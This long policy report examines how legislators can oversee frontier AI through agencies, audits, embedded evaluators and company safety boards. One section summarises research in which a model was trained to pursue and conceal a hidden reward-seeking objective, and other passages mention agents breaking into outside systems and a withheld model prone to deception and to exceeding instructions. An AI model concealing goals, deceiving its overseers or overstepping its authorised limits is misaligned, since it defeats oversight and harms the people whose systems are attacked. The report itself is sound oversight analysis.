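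To find out whether such offices change decisions, researchers would need to compare legislators' plans before and after they get advice. They could, for instance, brief a random half of a committee's members and compare their amendments with the other half's. Counting the reports an office publishes is much easier, but it measures only how busy the office is.

### Delegating to expert agencies

A legislature can avoid many technical decisions by setting a goal in law and leaving the details to an agency that employs specialists. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a government body for advanced AI, but the powers of these bodies are very different.

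| Body | Where it sits | Access to models | What can happen if a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The science ministry | By agreement with developers | It can warn the developer and ministers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department | By agreement with developers | It can warn the developer and other agencies |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Legal power to demand documents and test models | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model and impose fines |

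The British institute is exempt from civil service pay limits, which helps it attract specialists. Of the five steps of oversight, higher pay improves the interpretation of evidence but not enforcement, because it does not give the institute authority over a developer that stops cooperating.

The American center also has a weaker legal basis than an agency that Congress has established by statute. In 2025 the Commerce Department changed the center's name and mission without needing Congress's consent. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Enacting the bill would make it harder for a later administration to close the center.

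The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives its office much stronger powers from August 2026. The Commission can then fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the law. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts supports the office and can send it a formal alert about a model that seems to pose a serious risk. Experts from different fields can cover more of the evidence than any one official, and with their alerts the office doesn't have to spot every danger itself, though it still has to decide whether each alert is right.

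Legislators who delegate to a specialist agency must also oversee it, much as Congress had to oversee the research agencies in the 1960s. But an agency can publish its reasoning and answer to the courts, and it usually has less to gain from hiding a model's faults than the company selling the model does.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can investigate AI companies without an AI-specific law because its authority covers unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the commission had confirmed sending the subpoenas as part of an investigation it began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it also demanded testimony from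 Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it, but the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce a demand that a company refuses. FTC investigators could, for example, demand both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and ask why the two differ on how much AI had sped up the company's research.

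The commission's general power to investigate is effective for getting information, but its law limits how it can use that information to prevent harm. It can ask whether a company deceived its customers or harmed them unfairly, but it has no standard for how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. If a company openly described a dangerous model and sold it anyway, the commission would have to argue that the sale was unfair, which could take years in court. It also usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind. The commission would still need specialists to judge whether a company's safety tests were any good.

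### Whether expertise is the bottleneck

Kohn quotes Representative Sam Liccardo as saying that "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress". If a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to AI legislation, legislatures with more expert help should pass more of it, and members who agree on the facts should tend to agree on policy, but the evidence doesn't support either prediction very well.

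Hatz and colleagues cite counts of 181 AI bills in Congress and 191 in state legislatures in 2023. The states enacted 14 of theirs, while Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. State legislators generally have far less expert help than members of Congress, so expertise is unlikely to explain the difference. Party control may explain it, since many states are governed by a single party. However, many state laws dealt with narrow subjects, such as deepfakes in political advertising, which are easier to write rules for than the safety of frontier models.

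The same survey found that Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but different views on what to do about them. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought the government should regulate AI. More information about the risks would probably not have closed this gap, since the two groups already mostly agreed about them.

Kosar thinks Congress lacks the will to inform itself. He told Transformer that it can give its support agencies whatever staff and money it likes, but voters often assume it already employs too many people, and few members want to argue otherwise. Campaign money may also weaken the will to regulate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections.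 That would fund OTA for four years at its last annual budget, adjusted for inflation. These donors don't all want the same laws, and some AI companies favor more oversight.

Technical expertise does not help legislators question witnesses who do not appear. For example, Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, says the White House intervened so that the heads of Meta and Alphabet would not have to testify at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026.

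Political will and party conflict therefore seem to matter more than expertise for whether a legislature acts on AI. Expertise matters more for what the legislature does once it decides to act. Political will can also appear quickly. Among the officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% in about a year, during which ChatGPT launched. Support might rise even faster after a serious accident. Legislators would then want a bill within weeks, too little time to build an office like OTA, and might have to start from a draft a company had already written.

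## Outside auditors of AI developers

A *third-party audit* is an examination of a developer's claims and practices by a body the developer does not control. A legislature that has no time to study those claims may be able to use an audit that has already been done. Auditors can read documents that the developer won't publish, and they can spend months on a question that a legislator has only an afternoon to study. The legislator still has to judge whether the auditors were competent and whether the developer gave them access to the relevant evidence.

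### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the developer first agree on what the audit will cover, and a narrow scope can make a true finding misleading. Developers run many models at once, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may clear the best-known product while missing a riskier model that staff use internally. Evaluators have also often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

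Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, they can send it inputs and read its outputs. *Gray-box* access adds some information about the model's inner workings, and *white-box* access includes its weights. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) could use the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working out an answer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without safeguards to learn how bad things could get if the safeguards failed. They also want auditors to read internal records and interview staff, since auditors can't tell from a model's outputs whether managers followed the company's own release rules.

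The auditor then runs new tests, repeats some of the developer's, and works out what the results mean. It is easy to confuse whether a conclusion is true with whether the developer's evidence supports it. METR thought Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion on other grounds. If a developer refuses without a good reason to show the auditor something, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

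The developer can usually correct factual errors and remove secrets before publication. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one stopped being true, for example because the company had given the model a new tool.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

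Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit. The last column gives their January 2026 estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests and a few internal documents | One system has no glaring problems | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Now |
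| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; gray-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | In the areas sampled, the company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company's safety claims are very likely true | Deception that extends to the monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
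| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed large investments starting soon, and Brundage and colleagues described AAL-4 as infeasible when they wrote. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year.

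The largest jump is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They repeat only a sample of its tests. Suppose a company misreports five of 100 test results. An auditor who repeats ten tests at random has a 42% chance of including at least one of the five, and would have to repeat 37 to have a 90% chance. Sampling also can't uncover a test that the company ran but didn't report.

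The levels would help a generalist because they show what the auditor accepted without checking. But a legislator who hears that a model "passed an audit" may not ask at which level. Financial auditors have had this problem for decades, because much of the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise far less.

### A model with a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors can find a problem that a model conceals. During training, developers often use a *reward model*, a program that scores another model's answers. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained a version of Claude on made-up documents describing these flaws. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws and to hide that it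 was doing so. The model also exploited flaws left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to look for it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. They questioned the model, searched the data for odd patterns and used interpretability tools to look inside the model. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

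This is evidence that access matters, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams also differed in experience. Nor does the result show that access can replace skill, because everyone taking part was an AI researcher, and a company director would have found nothing in the same weights in three days.

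The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The training data contained documents describing the flaws, which a real developer's data might not, and the teams had good reason to expect flaws. All the teams examined the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how often auditors would wrongly report flaws in a harmless one. Anthropic has since repeated the test with AI agents. The result suggests that human auditors working at AAL-1 could miss such flaws, because their access to the model would be closest to what the losing team had.

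### METR inside Anthropic

METR now has much more access than that team had. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This resembles the way bank examiners work inside large banks, except that METR can't order Anthropic to do anything.

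By then METR was already two months into its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

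METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. On a simple reading, Anthropic's progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's extra help.

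These figures apply to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far they carry over to broader abilities. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. A legislator who read only that sentence would learn the right number but not what METR had measured.

METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than the public version's claim that it was below two. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed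 much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had seen only the redacted study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's confidence interval extends well above and below two, so the measurement alone can't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones. Anthropic had written in an earlier filing that it might meet the threshold imminently, so METR's report may not have prompted the new statement.

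Other METR staff reviewed a different part of the August report with much less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. They could examine the report's reasoning but had no separate data to compare it with.

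Anthropic kept some control over METR's study even after granting more access. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. An auditor at AAL-3 would have had the authority to continue the check. Anthropic also redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the acceleration. METR could disclose that it had relied on this material but could describe it only in general terms.

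Congress could get more information by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full study, a proposal Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Members would then need specialists to interpret the evidence, but these could be people Anthropic had not chosen.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names the four organizations that will take part in a pilot. Their work differs considerably, as shown by their own announcements and the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

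| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
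| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | It sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that this falls far short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*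 also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

The rule about confirming employees' statements could hide important facts. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was off for a week, and no record of this survives. If OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo Research can publish only that the company declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would have reason to suspect a problem but wouldn't know that it involved monitoring.

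Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, but the public will learn only about the released ones. This restriction affects the models that outsiders know least about. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Generalists can make good use of that list because they need no special training to ask OpenAI for its reasons.

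Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a bigger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Goodfire's role is harder to call an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Earlier in the autumn, METR also reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents.

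### New York City's law on hiring tools

Nobody has to hire METR or Transluce, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In the main calculation, the auditor divides the share of candidates selected from each sex and ethnic group by the share selected from the most-selected group. The law does not set a minimum for this ratio, which would be 0.75 for women if the software selected 40% of men and 30% of women.

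The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, along with rules on matters such as sick leave and debt collection. The State Comptroller's office examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These figures don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because the auditors called the instances potential and one company can account for several. Some summaries, such as one by the compliance vendor GLACIS, nevertheless report 17 violations.

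Part of the explanation, according to the Comptroller's notice reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), is that the department had particular trouble identifying noncompliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. From the outside, an employer that breaks the law by publishing nothing looks the same as one that has no such software. To tell them apart, an official has to ask the employer or the software's vendor.

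The department might have learned more from complaints, but applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. The Comptroller's auditors reported that the department received only two complaints about such software in two years. When they made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department's own compliance reviews also missed much of what there was to find. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller criticized these reviews as inaccurate and called enforcement "ineffective".

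A lack of technical knowledge seems to explain little of this. State auditors are generalists who examine every kind of public agency, yet they found far more in the same 32 companies. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues describe how 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 published bias audits. Noticing that an audit is missing takes no expertise, though deciding whether a program falls under the law can take some.

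The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to most of them. State auditors later examined how the city governs its own use of AI and criticized it for relying on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). In both cases, officials relied mostly on what the organizations they oversaw chose to tell them.

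### Who can audit the auditors

Local Law 144 had a second layer of oversight because state auditors could check the city's work. No public body has that role for the auditors of frontier AI, and few people may be able to fill it. METR has six people at Anthropic, will also assess OpenAI, and has run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. If METR had a blind spot, several companies might share it, and so might two of the public bodies best placed to notice it. A legislator who counted their agreement as independent support would make the mistake Goldman warns about.

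Funding may be a smaller problem for auditors than hiring. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, though METR also does other work. But auditors have to hire from the same pool as AI companies, which can pay more. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the METR team that was assessing it. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction.

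METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, apart from free use of its models. This avoids a problem financial auditors have had, which is depending on a few large clients for most of their income. But a company can still withdraw access, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Other evaluators may have stronger commercial ties. Anthropic lists the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture also partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. The proposal for AI Assurance Levels has coauthors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who might gain from a larger market for audits.

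Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, with separate endorsements for specialties. Accreditors could judge some things without knowing much about AI, such as an auditor's finances and computer security. Developers have reason to worry about security, since METR disclosed two security incidents this year, although it believes attackers reached nothing sensitive. Judging whether an auditor can find a hidden objective is harder. Accreditors could test this by giving applicants several models, only some of them with planted objectives, and counting both missed objectives and false positives.

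They also want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved its misleading accounts. The board's inspectors choose some of an audit firm's past audits, read the files and judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. This takes expertise, but much less work than repeating the audits.

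In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) studied whether the prospect of inspection changes how auditors behave. Some foreign governments had refused to let the board's inspectors in, so he could compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Auditors might issue more warnings because inspection makes them cautious, but that would not so easily explain the difference in earnings manipulation. Countries that refuse inspectors may also differ in other ways that affect these results.

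Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) avoided much of that problem in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* by comparing companies whose auditors came under inspection at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once inspections had begun, which suggests that they found the accounts more believable. Still, the board's staff found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, although they tend to choose audits where they expect trouble.

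Inspectors of AI auditors could learn little from comparing one audit with another, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and the auditing standards are new. Accountants, by contrast, audit thousands of listed companies every year under detailed standards. Inspectors of AI auditors could still read the evidence that Anthropic redacted and tell Congress whether it supports METR's conclusions, without publishing any of it. A few specialists could do this, provided that they had not come from METR or Anthropic.

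## Safety boards inside AI companies

METR can tell Anthropic that its evidence is weak, but it can't delay a model's release. Inside a company, that power may belong to a *safety board*, a committee or trust that can review or delay the release of AI systems, or choose the directors who can. Its members can see documents that the company doesn't publish, and they can act before customers get the model. But they usually have other jobs, and they rely on managers to tell them what is happening.

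### How a release decision reaches a board

OpenAI describes its review process in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, revised in April 2025. Staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reads both and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide whether to go ahead. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of board members, can review that decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse the decision.

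OpenAI's safety committee hears about a model mainly from people who have already decided to release it. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee also gets reports on models already in use and has regular contact with safety staff. OpenAI did not specify how long members would have to review the evidence, or promise them their own staff. At three minutes a page, a member could read a 120-page system card in six hours, but any new test the member requested could take weeks to run.

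Bad news may also fail to reach the committee. Suppose that testers find a serious problem, and that their managers, the advisory group and the company's leaders each have an 80% chance of passing it on clearly. The committee then has only about a 51% chance of getting a clear report. This can happen because each group shortens what it received, even if nobody lies. Direct contact with the testers would help more than a better-written briefing.

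Under Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", another senior employee, decided whether to go ahead. They had to share their decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust first, but they did not need either body's approval.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September. The remaining members were Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

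The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its new business structure. Under this structure, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of a company that could more easily raise money and make profits. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations in its safety and security decisions. Kolter would sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he could attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information it received about safety decisions. The committee's other three members also sat on the company's board, so they had to consider its business too.

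Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Even a published count of refusals would be hard to interpret, since a count of zero could mean that the committee approves whatever it receives or that managers hold back models they expect it to reject.

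OpenAI's next major releases showed how little outsiders can learn. In early September 2026, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Relaying a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. Kolter had not commented publicly on recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems.

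Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The committee may have known about this behavior and thought the safeguards were good enough, so the finding doesn't prove that it made a mistake. But nobody outside OpenAI can check what evidence the committee saw or whether it asked for changes.

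On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, attributes the explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson presents the decision as the company's and does not mention the committee. The committee may have insisted on the cancellation, or managers may have cancelled the release before the committee had to intervene.

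That month, the OpenAI Foundation appointed another specialist, Paul Christiano, to its board and the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano had helped develop a standard method of training language models on human feedback when he worked at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

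Christiano can probably spot a weak alignment test without help, and Nakasone knows about hacking. But none of the five is a biologist, so they would have to trust someone else on whether a model could help make a pathogen. Hiring such rare experts also takes them away from other oversight work. Christiano advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but because of his new role he has withdrawn from all its model evaluations, not only those of OpenAI's models.

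### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic took a different approach. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but carries the right to elect and remove some of the board. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the Trust's lawyers explained that it would start by choosing one of five directors and eventually choose three. The Trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

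Anthropic expected the Trust to focus on extreme risks, not everyday business. For example, trustees could choose directors who would reward managers for testing models carefully rather than for being first to market. Trustees have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

The first five trustees included Christiano, who left in 2024. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees in October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI research, although Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology.

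A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. The ban on holding a financial stake keeps trustees from profiting while they serve, but they may still hope for a job like his.

The Trust's majority was also weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reported on October 7 that one of the four board seats the Trust fills had been empty since May, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. In a tie, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally has the deciding vote. The trustees could have fixed this by filling the seat, which they could do without knowing anything about AI.

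Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, shows that the company's seven founders will together have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose. The filing also discloses that the board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is an AI specialist, though Narasimhan's work has involved deciding whether trial results justify selling a drug, which may help him question a safety claim. Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

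Accounts differ on what the Trust can stop. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, said it could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. In contrast, loops describes a more limited power, based on the company's charter. Anthropic must warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the Trust would then presumably have to act through its directors.

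Other people can also overrule the trustees. Anthropic disclosed at the start that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, a provision Fortune (2026) calls a "kill switch". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

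### Judging models or choosing directors

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Members' fields | Machine learning, AI alignment, cybersecurity, business, law | Global health, national security, economics, astrophysics |
| Main power | Delay a release | Choose four of seven directors |
| Main sources of information | Briefings by company leaders, contact with safety staff | Notice of certain actions, discussions with the board and managers |
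| Speed | Can act before a release, if it sees the evidence early enough | Can take months to change how the company decides |

The trustees' lack of AI training matters less than it would for OpenAI's committee, because the trustees judge people more often than they judge models. Someone who has run a large institution can tell whether a candidate for director asks hard questions and has been willing to lose a job over the answers. But the trustees also have to know when their directors are failing. If a director approved a dangerous model after a poor review, trustees who could not follow the review might not notice the mistake until the model hurt someone.

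OpenAI's committee can examine the review itself, but it depends more on what each briefing contains. The outside assessors working at OpenAI will soon give it their unredacted findings as well. A company could combine the two designs by having a trust choose directors and requiring some of them to be specialists who review releases.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later, he was set to return, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The four directors who dismissed him included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy, so the episode does not prove, as people often claim, that amateurs can't govern an AI company.

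Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that chief executive Sam Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman disputed her account. If she was right, the board lacked information, and more technical training would not have helped, because directors can't question a launch they haven't been told about.

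The directors also could not enforce their decision to dismiss Altman, though nobody seriously disputed their legal right to make it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Insisting on the decision could have left the directors in control of a company with almost no staff. They had not explained themselves well or won over employees and investors in advance. Sutskever, who soon changed sides, later testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He meant that it lacked experience of running a board, which a generalist is more likely to have than a scientist.

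WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the episode for OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode therefore did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees are less likely to revolt over it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without a similar crisis. The main power of Anthropic's Trust is closer to dismissing a chief executive, which failed in 2023, than to delaying a model. If Mowshowitz is right about the filing, Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule the Trust with their votes, without having to threaten to leave.

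### Whether expert directors improve oversight

Too few AI safety boards exist to compare, but researchers have studied a similar question in finance. Since 2003, American regulators have required listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the company's accounts, includes a financial expert.

In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005), Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 American companies that had corrected their published earnings with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. Corrections were less common at companies where an independent director with financial expertise sat on the board or audit committee. Having more independent directors made no clear difference by itself. This suggests that independent directors are not much use without relevant expertise, though the pattern could also arise because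 honest managers are more willing to recruit experts.

The kind of expertise seems to matter too. Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu (2005) examined how share prices reacted when companies appointed 702 outside directors to audit committees between 1993 and 2002. Prices rose on average when the appointee had accounting experience, but not when the appointee had broader financial experience, such as running a company. The gain appeared only at companies whose governance was already fairly strong. These price changes reflect what investors expected of the new directors and don't measure how well they did the job.

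Other experts have influenced companies in ways that did not serve shareholders. Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2008) followed 282 large American companies from 1988 to 2001. When commercial bankers joined boards, companies raised more outside money, but the extra money went to companies with good credit and few good investments, which suited lenders better than shareholders. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. Shareholders may have wanted that risk, and the expert directors may have helped managers take it.

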